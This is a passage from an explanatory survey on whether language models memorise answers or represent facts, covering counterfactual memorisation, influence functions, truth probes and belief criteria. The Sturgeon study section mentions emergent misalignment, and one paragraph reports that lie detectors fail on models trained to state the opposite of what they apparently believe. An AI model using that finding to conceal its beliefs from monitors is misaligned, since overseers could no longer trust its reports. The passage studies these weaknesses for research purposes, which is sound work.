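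Measuring the effect of one document takes more than two models, because training runs vary too much by chance. If accuracy on the Paris page typically varies by 0.04 between runs, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 0.06, six times the effect in the table. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three collections of web text, each model on a quarter of about two million documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300, which would reduce the standard error in this example to about 0.005.

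In their results, tables, text in capitals and passages in several languages scored highest, followed by news reports of particular events. Pages built from a common template scored low. Among documents with near-copies in the collection, the score fell as the number of copies rose (a correlation of −0.39). Some very difficult documents also scored low, because even the models that had trained on them predicted them badly.

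The name "counterfactual memorisation" can mislead anyone who wants to know whether a model has memorised an answer. Zhang and colleagues designed the measure to filter out general knowledge, such as their example "Paris is a city in France". But if a model had only memorised "Paris" as the reply to a common sentence, any one page containing that sentence would also score near zero. A page would score high if a model learned a rare fact from it alone, even if the model could then use the fact to answer many questions.

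### Depending on a document and depending on a fact

Removing one document tests whether a model depends on that document. To test whether it depends on the fact as the texts report it, we have to decide what each document that bears on the fact would contain if the fact were different, and then change all of them to match.

A similar subtraction works for both tests. Zhang and colleagues define the *counterfactual influence* of x on another text x′ as the average accuracy on x′ of models trained with x, minus that of models trained without it. If x′ is a question about the capital of France with its answer, this gives the answer's dependence on one document. For the fact, we can use

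dependence = P(answers "Paris" | texts report Paris) − P(answers "Paris" | texts report another city)

This combines Roush's two conditional probabilities into one number, which is 0.93 for the invented Procedure A in the discussion of tracking and 0.06 for Procedure B.

The two tests can give four combinations of results:

| One document removed | Every known document changed to Lyon | Likely explanation |
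|---|---|---|
| Still "Paris" | "Lyon" | Many documents supply the answer, and the model follows them |
| No longer "Paris" | "Lyon" | The model follows the texts but relies heavily on one of them |
| Still "Paris" | Still "Paris" | The answer comes from a guess, such as the largest city, or from documents the researcher missed |
| No longer "Paris" | Still "Paris" | The model relies on a document that the researcher did not recognise as being about the capital |

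A leaked answer key could produce the last combination. If a web page lists the answers to a multiple-choice test as "14: B", a search for documents about France won't find it. The page stays in the training data after the rewriting, and a model that memorised it keeps choosing B, the option for Paris. Chance variation between runs could produce the same pattern, so the researcher should repeat the runs before attributing it to an answer key.

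We would expect the first combination for a well-known fact, but a table of strings compiled from the rewritten texts would also produce it. We could detect such a table only if the change were limited to some kinds of sentence.

Influence scores between news reports give some indication of how far learning carried over from one wording to another. Zhang and colleagues found that a report on a book by Pope Benedict XVI had a memorisation score of 0.165 and an influence of 0.121 on a nearly identical report. A report on a recall of turkey meat had a higher memorisation score, 0.209, but its influence on a differently worded report of the same recall was only 0.036. This could mean that the models had retained more of the wording than of the events. However, the scores cover every token in a report, and most tokens don't depend on the shared facts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more capable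 models would show strong influence between documents with no wording in common, and suggest testing this with old and new versions of Wikipedia articles.

### Three ways to measure memorised strings

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, much of the research on memorisation has measured only how well a model reproduces a string. *Rethinking Memorization Measures and their Implications in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with two that require retraining. All three track loss, a measure of prediction error, over successive epochs (passes through the training data).

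| Measure | A string counts as memorised once its loss is below | What the measure needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recollection-based | A fixed threshold, such as 0.2 | The trained model and the string |
| Counterfactual | The loss, at the same epoch, of a model trained without the string | The training data and a retrained model for each string |
| Contextual | The lowest loss that the model trained without the string reaches at any epoch | The same, with the loss at every epoch |

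The contextual threshold represents how well a model can predict the string just by learning the language it belongs to. These are invented losses for one string:

| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the string | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Trained without it | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

Counterfactual memorisation starts at epoch 2, because the loss of 2.0 is below 2.2. Contextual memorisation starts at epoch 3, when the loss first falls below 1.8. Under the recollection-based measure, the string is still not memorised by epoch 4. At that epoch, the counterfactual score is (2.4 − 0.6) ÷ 2.4 = 0.75 and the contextual score is (1.8 − 0.6) ÷ 1.8 = 0.67. The contextual score can never exceed the counterfactual score.

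Ghosh and colleagues used strings from artificial grammars so they could control how common and how predictable the strings were. Their tests produced the reversed ranking of three strings mentioned earlier, in which the recollection-based measure flagged the most common string first and the other two measures flagged it last.

They also counted memorised strings at the epoch when models were best at predicting new strings. The contextual measure flagged almost every training string as memorised in an unpredictable language, but only a few in a predictable one. A recollection threshold of 0.2 did the opposite, flagging none in the unpredictable language and almost all in the predictable one. More training data raised the recollection-based scores and lowered the other two.

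When a model can't be retrained, Ghosh and colleagues compare it with a second model trained on different data. They took 10,000 strings from Pythia-1B's training data that Pythia could reproduce, and tested OLMo-1B on them. OLMo reproduced 52% of the strings with at least 90% accuracy, and did at least as well as Pythia on 39%. Many of the strings were easy to predict, such as a list of consecutive dates. But both models' training data may include the same software licences and other widely copied texts, so OLMo's success doesn't prove that Pythia hadn't memorised the strings.

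The contextual measure is the best of the three at not counting predictable text as memorised. But it can't distinguish a memorised answer from a represented fact when the fact is arbitrary, like a birthday. A model that learns a birthday will count as having memorised the string, no matter how many questions it can answer about the date.

### Correcting for common endings

Some endings are likely after almost any text. A model might complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because John Doe is a common placeholder name, even if that exact sentence was in its training data. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, correct for this without retraining. They divide a training sequence into an opening p and an ending s, and count it as memorised if it meets two conditions:

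- P(s | p) > m
- P(s | p) ÷ P(s) > n

The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce the ending after its own opening. The second requires the ending to be much more likely there than elsewhere. To estimate P(s), they average the ending's probability after many openings q drawn at random from the training data:

P(s) ≈ [P(s | q₁) + P(s | q₂) + … + P(s | q_c)] ÷ c

If an ending has a probability of 0.30 after its own opening, the ratio is 3 when its average probability is 0.10 and 3,000 when its average probability is 0.0001.

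Tiwari and colleagues applied this to the openly released Llama and OPT models. They used thousands of sequences in which 50 tokens led up to a four-token name of a person, place or organisation. They set m at 0.01 and c at 5,000, and chose n for each model from its average ratio on endings known to be easy to predict. Up to 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. In a separate set of longer sequences that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed it.

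The published ratios cast some doubt on these figures. A passage ending in "Saginaw Bay" has a ratio of 2.9. If it also met the first condition, the average probability of that ending after a random passage would be at least 0.3%, which seems too high for the name of a bay in Michigan. The 90% figure is hard to rely on until someone checks how these ratios were calculated.

Tiwari and colleagues also compared their ratio with counterfactual memorisation, using small GPT-2 models and 50 sequences from Wikipedia text. The correlation was 0.71, but with only 50 sequences the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.54 to 0.83. For each comparison model, they removed only the exact sequence from the training data and kept every other occurrence of the name, so they tested dependence on a passage rather than on a fact.

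The two measures can give opposite results for well-known facts. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.90 after "The capital of France is" and 0.0005 after a random passage. The ratio is 1,800, so the prior-aware measure would probably count the sentence as memorised. Removing any one document that contains the sentence would barely change the prediction, so its counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero. The prior-aware measure corrects for how common the word "Paris" is, but not for how many documents connect it to France.

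### Invented biographies

None of these measures requires a model to use what it has learned to answer a new question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether small models, now several generations old, could do this. A model trained on the web might answer correctly because its training data contains a copy of the question, so they invented 100,000 people and controlled all the training data about them.

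Each biography gave the person's date of birth, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the details at random, except that the place of work depended on the employer. They trained a model with 124 million weights from scratch on the biographies, finetuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model could learn what a question looks like from finetuning, but it could learn the answers about the other half only from the biographies.

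When each person had one biography in a single wording, the model could memorise the text and still score as low as 0% on the questions. Larger models, longer training and different finetuning settings didn't solve the problem. Accuracy improved greatly when the training data contained several versions of each biography, reworded or with the sentences reordered. Another change tested was replacing "he" or "she" with the person's full name.

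In Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, if a biography always gives the date of birth before the birthplace, the model can learn to predict "Princeton" from all the preceding text, including the date. But a question supplies only the name. When the order of the sentences varies, the name is the only reliable clue, so the model learns to link each detail to it. Allen-Zhu and Li supported this by training probes on the model's activations.

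However, a model can sometimes learn to use a fact from a single wording. Mixing the questions about half of the people into the original training gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even though each person had only one biography. Accuracy was 77.7% when another language model had written the biographies in a more natural style. In another experiment, giving varied biographies to only some of the people also raised accuracy on those with one biography each. So whether a model can use a fact depends partly on what it learns about other facts, and on when questions first appear in its training.

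This test gives the best evidence in this group that training text can leave a model with a memorised answer. It changes how the facts are presented but not the facts themselves, and it compares reciting a biography with answering a question about it. But the test has just one question for each detail, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" A model could pass by learning to go from a name to a city, without being able to name anyone born in Princeton. Passing therefore shows that the model can use a fact it learned from statements to answer one kind of question, but representing the fact requires more than that.

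Allen-Zhu and Li report that the results held in a follow-up with 20 million people, and that other researchers confirmed them on Llama-7B. A 2024 paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models can store and found a limit of about 2 bits per weight. A date of birth in the invented biographies has 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits, so storing one would take roughly eight weights. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion weights could hold more than all the facts in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. If so, many failures to answer are probably due more to how a model stores or retrieves a fact than to a lack of capacity.

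That fits what Calderon and colleagues found in much larger models, which encoded nearly all of the Wikipedia facts but often failed to recall the rare ones. Rare facts probably appear in fewer wordings as well as fewer documents, though the study did not separate the two.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

An *influence function* estimates the effect of leaving out a document without training a new model. It starts from the finished model and calculates how the weights would shift if the document counted slightly less in training. With n training documents, the estimated shift from removing x is

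change in weights ≈ (1 ÷ n) × H⁻¹ × g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on x changes as each weight changes, and H describes how sharply the average loss curves. A second calculation converts the shift into a change in the model's answer.

Influence functions can accurately estimate the effect of removing one training item but be badly wrong when half of the data is removed. Suppose a model has a single weight, which training sets to the average of ten numbers: 14, 7, 7, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The average is 5. Removing the 14 lowers it to 4, a change of −1, and the influence function gives (5 − 14) ÷ 10 = −0.9. Removing the five largest numbers lowers the average to 2, a change of −3, but the estimate is only −1.5. Rewriting every document about the capital of France may also be too large a change for the method to estimate accurately.

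Adding up the estimated effects of removing single documents can underestimate the effect of removing them all together. If a thousand pages name Paris as the capital of France, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, so the thousand estimates add up to very little. Removing all the pages at once could still stop the model from answering correctly.

For a language model with 112 million weights, the size that Zhang and colleagues used, H has more than 10¹⁶ entries, so researchers have to approximate it too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found influence functions in neural networks computationally demanding and fragile, and they estimated influence from their 400 retrained models instead. Influence functions are therefore better for finding documents that may matter than for replacing retraining. Zhang and colleagues also mention a method that predicts a model's behaviour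 from the list of examples it trained on, but fitting it for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, required training about 300,000 models.

### Cost, access and model size

Zhang and colleagues needed 1,200 training runs, using models that were tiny even for 2021. Nobody is likely to do the same with a leading model. Researchers could test facts with fewer runs by changing many unrelated facts at once. For example, each of 20 runs could alter a random half of 1,000 facts, so that each fact would be unchanged in about ten runs and altered in the others. Finetuning an existing model on documents that assert a false claim takes even less compute, but that model has already learned the true claim.

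Most outside researchers also lack the training data of commercial models. When a model's training data is public, they can at least compare facts that are in it with facts that are not. Gu and colleagues searched a collection of 97 million documents for the answers to questions that people had typed into Google. A model with 1.9 billion weights, trained on that collection, answered 19.6% of the questions whose answers they found, and 0.8% of the others. The gap can't be attributed entirely to the training data, because questions with no supporting document may also be about more obscure subjects.

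Finding every document relevant to a fact is harder. Gu and colleagues checked at most 100 candidate documents for each question and used a language model to discard accidental matches, such as a page about a song called "Paris". A large web collection probably has far more than 100 pages that name the capital of France. Other pages imply it without stating it, for instance by using "Paris" to mean the French government.

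Results from small models may not apply to large ones. Zhang and colleagues' models predicted only 28–50% of tokens correctly in new text. They also made 60 passes through their training data, and more passes increased memorisation. Larger models usually make far fewer. In Tiwari and colleagues' tests, larger models reproduced more training sequences, but a smaller proportion of those sequences counted as memorised on the prior-aware measure. The smallest models that Gu and colleagues tested, with 561 million weights, answered only about 1% of questions from memory even when the answer was in the training data, so they had little factual knowledge to test.

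## Reading facts from the model's internal states

Anyone who has a model's weights can record its activations without retraining it or seeing its training data. A *truth probe* uses those activations to predict whether a statement the model has just read is true.

### How a truth probe works

Building a truth probe takes four steps:

1. Collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Lyon".
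2. Feed each statement to the model and record its activations at one layer. (A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token.) Researchers usually take the list for the last token, because information flows forward and only the last token can draw on the whole statement. Call this list h.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts the labels "true" and "false" from h.
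4. Try the classifier on statements about a topic that was not in its training set.

The usual classifier is

P(true) = σ(w·h + b)

Here w contains one coefficient for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of their products. The constant b is added to that sum, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. In real models h has thousands of numbers, but suppose it had only two, and fitting gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If the Paris sentence produced h = (1.2, 0.4), then w·h + b would be 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probe would output 0.82. If the Lyon sentence produced h = (0.3, 1.1), the total would be −1.0 and the output 0.27.

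*Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes an early attempt by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell to read facts from a model's internal states. They used 6,084 statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained probes on five topics and tested them on the sixth, so a probe that had only learned which cities are in which countries would have failed on animals. The probes did fairly well on the topics left out of training.

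If a probe succeeds on a new topic, the activations contain information that correlates with truth, but the model may not use it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, imagine an internal state with two parts, where the first contains the information and later layers use only the second. A probe would find the information even though it had no effect on the output. Because a linear probe can combine thousands of numbers, it may well find a simple property that the model doesn't use. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change.

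The probe's output is not the model's own degree of confidence. If the probe outputs 0.82, that number comes from fitting the probe to reduce its errors, and the model might have no corresponding probability.

### Control tasks

A flexible enough probe can learn a task by itself, much as a table of strings can hold any list of answers. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They worked with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 available, so that "dog" might always count as a past-tense verb. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. They call the difference between the two scores *selectivity*:

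selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Without the random-tag control, the network would have looked slightly better than the linear probe.

To adapt this to truth, suppose we have 500 pairings of a country with a city, half of them correct, and write each pairing in ten wordings. We train a probe on eight of the wordings and test it on the other two. It could do well by recognising the pairing of France with Paris and recalling that its label was "true". For the control, we toss a coin for each pairing and use the result as its label in all ten wordings. These are invented results, in per cent:

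| Probe | Real labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 91 | 64 | 27 |
| Small neural network | 94 | 92 | 2 |

The network's score of 94% is weak evidence about the model, because the network could have scored 92% just by memorising pairings. The linear probe's 91% is better evidence, because the probe could have scored only 64% that way. Testing on new pairings would also prevent this problem, because memorised labels wouldn't help.

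Selectivity is only a rough correction. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that had looked unusually selective in other tests still reached 74.5% on random labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone. Activations that identify each word very clearly make any labelling of words easier to learn.

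More recent work uses controls to test whether a probe is detecting something other than its target. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a chain of reasoning would work when transplanted. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better than their controls. To check whether a probe for truth is only detecting sentence length, a tester could similarly shuffle the true and false labels among statements of equal length.

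The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property the researcher had in mind. A probe that detected how familiar a sentence is would also fail on labels assigned by coin toss, and so would be highly selective.

### Truth or familiarity

People write "The capital of France is Paris" far more often than "The capital of France is Lyon". A probe that separates the two might therefore be detecting how familiar or likely each sentence is. The scores from Azaria and Mitchell's probes correlated with sentence length and word frequency.

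One way to separate truth from familiarity is to keep the sentence fixed and change the text before it, so that the same words are true in one case and false in another. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, did this with descriptions of pictures. The prompt called a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" correct or incorrect, and the probe then scored the statement "The children are wet". In other versions, they replaced the premise with an unrelated one, swapped its contents for random characters, or left it out. The scores below are invented:

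| Text before "The children are wet" | Probe score | What the score should be |
|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.55 | The baseline |
| The premise, called correct | 0.85 | Higher than the baseline |
| The premise, called incorrect | 0.40 | No higher than the baseline |
| An unrelated premise | 0.64 | About the baseline |
| Random characters | 0.58 | The baseline |

The relevant premise raises the score by 0.30. The unrelated one raises it by 0.09, 30% as much, when it should have almost no effect. Schouten and colleagues express errors as a proportion of the relevant premise's effect so that they can compare probes that react strongly with probes that react weakly.

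One study tested several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and OLMo, models with 7 or 13 billion parameters that are now well out of date. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, which they would not do if they measured only a fixed familiarity with the statement. But irrelevant text often changed their scores too.

The design has a gap, because a premise about children playing in water also makes "The children are wet" a more *likely* thing to read next. To separate truth from likelihood in context, a tester needs contexts in which a falsehood is the expected sentence. For example, the prompt could introduce either an extract from an atlas or a list of common mistakes about geography:

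| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Likely in context | "Paris" in the atlas | "Lyon" in the list of mistakes |
| Unlikely in context | "Paris" in the list of mistakes | "Lyon" in the atlas |

A probe for truth should give similar scores within each column, while a probe for likelihood should give similar scores within each row.

A probe could be expected to follow either the prompt's premises or the model's own assessment of them. If a prompt says that the French government sits in Lyon and then that the parliament meets there, the model could accept the second claim because of the first, or it could disregard the first as false. Schouten and colleagues score probes against both expectations, and no probe that responds to premises can satisfy both. A probe that simply follows the prompt is unsuitable for finding out what a model has stored about France.

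### Negated statements, then and now

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on LLaMA 30b, a model from 2023, and the probes again did well on new topics. They then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and five of the six probes did worse than chance. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) later summarised the result as a fall in accuracy on common facts from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on the original statements and a different set of negated ones helped surprisingly little.

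Scores below chance suggest that the probes were detecting a consistent feature other than truth. For example, "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" still links the earth, the sun and orbiting, so a probe that responded to familiar associations would wrongly classify it as true.

Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation so that the two outputs add up to about 1 without both being near 0.5. The probes met this requirement, but their accuracy was only 50–57%. Some had only learned to detect the negation. A probe that gives every sentence without "not" a score of 1 and every sentence with it a score of 0 meets the requirement perfectly.

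These results are dated, and the probes may have read the wrong layers. They used layers near the end of the model, but a commenter on the post pointed out that middle layers seem to have more to do with concepts and less with choosing the next token. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark later built probes from simple, uncontroversial statements, including negated ones, and the probes generalised well between their datasets. But Herrmann and Levinstein note that the direction separating true from false seemed to differ between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

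Probes on more recent models can distinguish simple true statements from false ones very well. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained probes on 800 true and 800 false statements and tested them on new statements in a chat format. The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B, and 99% of the time in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. In Llama, the probe worked only at deeper layers and was no better than chance between layers 24 and 30.

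Lie detectors perform much worse when a model has been trained to state the opposite of what it apparently believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested 13 such models, checking their hidden beliefs by reading their written reasoning and by testing whether the beliefs carried over to other tasks. The performance of every detector based on activations or output probabilities dropped sharply on these models, although the same detectors had improved with model capability when ordinary models were prompted to lie. A language model that judged the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the study had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

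### Four criteria for a belief

We often learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect its winnings and might not care about them. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth, which they describe as an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and helps determine the output. They give four criteria for calling such a representation belief-like, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

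*Accuracy* requires the tag to be right about claims that the model should be in a position to know. Accuracy alone is weak evidence that the tag tracks truth, because researchers can only train and test probes on settled facts. For these, "true" nearly coincides with "commonly believed", "easy to verify online" and "found in textbooks", so the tag could be tracking one of those instead. Adding negated sentences rules out some of these alternatives, but researchers can't add disputed claims because nobody could label them reliably.

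*Coherence* requires the tags to be consistent with each other. If "Paris is in France" counts as true, then "Paris is not in France" should count as false, and rewording either should make no difference. The tags should also stay consistent when sentences are combined, as in "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". But many properties other than truth are coherent in this sense. For example, the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, always equals 1.

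*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the tag work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This would allow researchers to use a probe on claims whose truth they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement, because a model that tracked truth differently in each subject would still be tracking truth. A signal for how common a claim is would also meet the requirement if it were uniform across subjects.

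*Use* requires the model to rely on the tag to produce its output. This is hard to test because true beliefs help a model deceive as well as inform, so we can't always predict how its answers should change when we alter the tag. A model could also rely on a signal for familiarity, and altering that signal would change its answers too.

The table of strings shows how a memorised answer would fare:

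| Criterion | Result for a memorised answer |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Passes for the stored wording |
| Coherence | Fails on negations, rewordings and combinations that have no row of their own |
| Uniformity | Could pass, if one signal marks a match with any stored row, whatever its subject |
| Use | Passes, because the matching row produces the reply |

Coherence therefore does most of the work here. A memorised answer could pass the other three, at least on familiar sentences.

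The criteria also concern a general tag that marks statements as true, while a representation of a fact has to help the model answer many questions about that fact. A model might have a good truth tag and apply it to "The capital of France is Paris" only because it has memorised that sentence. To find out whether the model represents the fact, a tester would need to probe many statements that depend on it, including ones that nobody is likely to have written down.

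### When a network has learned a world model

Li and colleagues ask a related question about a network's representation of its surroundings. They don't treat accurate output as enough to show that a network has one. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, but it would seem odd to say that the program has a model of the game.

Their definition follows information through four stages. The world is in some state w. A process of observation, α, turns w into the network's input, such as a text. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the input into activations. A simple function g, such as a linear probe, then reads something from the activations. The network contains a world model if the result matches a simple description of the world itself, φ(w):

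φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w)))

In one example, w includes the feelings of someone writing a product review, and the input is the text of the review. A network trained to predict the next character had a single neuron whose activity matched those feelings.

This equation is easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

- The model is *learned* if no equally simple function could read the same description directly from the input. Counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography and of which capital belongs to which country. If a network's input included those counts, finding the same picture in its activations wouldn't show that the network had worked anything out.
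- It is *emergent* if no simple function could read the description from the output. If a prompt asks whether a statement is true, the activations must at some point contain the coming answer, and a probe might detect only that.
- It is *causal* if it affects the output in the expected way. When researchers fixed the review neuron at one value, the network wrote positive text, and when they fixed it at another, the text became negative.

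The first condition suggests an easy check for any truth probe, which is to train the same kind of classifier on the words of the statements alone, without the language model. If that classifier does as well as the probe, the activations add nothing to the probe's accuracy.

The definition fits information in the input better than facts stored in the weights. A frozen model computes the same activations for "What is the capital of France?" whichever city is the capital, so the equation would fail if the capital were Lyon. The equation can still hold if we keep the world's capitals fixed and let w vary only in which country a writer has in mind. Li and colleagues call a world model *local* if it applies only to some states of the world, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have only local ones.

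### Active and stored attitudes

The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes two kinds of attitude a system can have towards a claim. A *dispositional* attitude is stored and can become active, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. An *occurrent* attitude is currently active, such as the judgement someone makes while comparing two countries' medal totals. In a neural network, the weights would hold dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones.

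Activations recorded while a model reads a statement are direct evidence only of its occurrent attitudes, meaning those active at that moment. The statement supplies the answer, so a probe may give the right verdict on a rare fact that the model can't recall when asked, just as someone who can't name the capital of Australia may still recognise "The capital of Australia is Canberra" as true. A probe may also miss a fact that the model has stored but doesn't use when reading the tester's sentence.

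A system can have a dispositional attitude to a claim whether it represents the fact or has memorised the answer. Anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France is also disposed to accept "Paris is the capital of France or whales are fish", and infinitely many similar claims. Nobody stores all of these, so the definition of a dispositional attitude must include claims that a system can work out when it needs them. But then a table with a separate row for the French parliament and a system that infers the parliament's location from the capital have the same dispositional attitude about where the parliament is. They differ in the computation that turns stored information into an active judgement, and one set of activations at one layer shows only part of that computation.

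### Do role-playing models believe what they say?

A model playing Aristotle will say that the sun goes round the earth. Sturgeon and colleagues studied whether such role-play changes only a model's words or also its internal representation of truth. The roles were ten historical figures, including Darwin, and five general types of person from past eras. The researchers use "belief" as shorthand for a combination of probe scores and behaviour.

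For each persona, they compared two kinds of false statement on the same topics. *Era-believed* statements are ones the persona would have accepted, such as "an invisible aether carries light", which Darwin probably believed. *Era-false* statements are ones the persona would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so present-day truth can't explain a difference between them.

They induced the personas with written instructions, biographical facts in the prompt, finetuning on 300 in-character answers, and a longer procedure called Open Character Training. For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, in which finetuning on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, leads to bad behaviour in general.

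Probe scores were set so that 0 was the average for ordinary false statements and 1 the average for true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues also ran two tests of behaviour. In one, the model had apparently just made a false claim, and they told it that many experts disagreed. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
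|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After finetuning on a persona, the model answered 98% of questions about its identity in character. But the probe's scores hardly changed, and the model usually backed down when challenged, often while staying in character. Prompting also had little effect on the internal representation. So if a model playing a role says that Lyon is the capital of France, this is weak evidence that it has lost the fact that Paris is the capital.

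The rows of the table are not strictly comparable, because the 0.28 comes from claims that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while the other two rises come from era-believed claims. Elsewhere, the study reports the Open Character Training figure as a gap between era-believed and era-false statements at an earlier layer.

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and their results give some support to this concern. After persona finetuning, claims believed in the persona's era scored 0.43 on average, a rise of only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above ordinary falsehoods. Old scientific errors are plausible and people have often written them down, which would raise their scores on a probe for likelihood. The scores do relate to behaviour, since models with personas defended higher-scoring claims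 more often, but the correlation was only 0.21.

The study also relies on probes still working while a model plays a role. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, particularly at separating correct from incorrect answers given under the same persona. Sturgeon and colleagues had used an easier test, checking their probes on ordinary statements in a chat format. They also placed each statement in the user's message, while von Klinski and colleagues used answers the models had generated, and this may explain part of the difference. The finding that role-play leaves a model's representation of truth mostly intact is plausible but not secure until someone runs both tests with the same probes.

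### Doubts about belief

Some researchers think it is a mistake to say that language models have beliefs. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches together sequences of words without any reference to their meaning. Murray Shanahan accepts that a model may contain knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopaedia does. If someone said that Wikipedia "knew" that Burundi is south of Rwanda, we would take it as a figure of speech. For Shanahan, belief in the full sense requires the ability to tell truth from falsehood, and a basic language model only predicts which words are likely to follow others.

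Levinstein and Herrmann reply that anyone who says predicting words rules out belief is confusing a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make money. Similarly, tracking what is true might help a model predict text. This is a good reply, but it does not show that any model has beliefs, which Levinstein and Herrmann treat as an open empirical question.

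Probes are of limited help with that question. With enough effort, someone could train a classifier that uses the encyclopaedia pages mentioning a statement's subject to predict whether the statement is true. Its success would show that the encyclopaedia contains the information, which Shanahan already grants. To answer him, researchers would need to show that the model itself distinguishes true statements from false ones and that this distinction affects what it does.

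## Changing internal states to see whether the model uses them

The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. For example, the name *a* refers to John and the predicate *F* means "is bald", so together they say that John is bald. Any name can combine with any predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. One speaker could master it with 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence. Another could have 20 dispositions, one for each word, and a rule for combining them. Both would understand every sentence, so we couldn't tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean.

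The two speakers would learn and forget differently, though. Suppose both have just learned that *aF* means John is bald and *bG* means Harry is happy. The speaker who learns word by word can work out that *bF* means Harry is bald, but the other has to be taught it separately. If an injury destroys one stored item, the word-by-word speaker may lose all ten sentences about John, while the other loses only one sentence.

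A language model that answers ten questions about each of ten capitals may have memorised the 100 answers separately, or it may have a single state for each capital, such as France's, that helps with all ten questions about it. A probe can't show which of these the model uses, so researchers change the activations and see which answers change.

### Damage and revision

The pattern of damage can mislead us about how information is stored. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) describes a case from the philosopher Martin Davies, in which a speaker stores all 100 sentence meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells need two nutrients to survive, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. A blockage in one row destroys the stored meaning of every sentence containing a particular name, because those cells share a supply line. The speaker then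 seems to have forgotten a word, even though the grid has no entries for individual words.

Davies also considers how speakers revise what they have stored. If *a* turns out to refer to Jack and not John, the speaker who stores the meaning of each word changes one entry, which changes the meanings of ten sentences. The speaker who stores the meaning of each sentence in a grid has to rewrite ten cells.

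Revision can also distinguish between two designs that damage can't. The first has a single rule for combining names with predicates, while the second has a separate copy of the rule for each of the ten predicates. Losing a predicate removes ten sentences in both designs, but changing how words combine takes one revision in the first and ten in the second.

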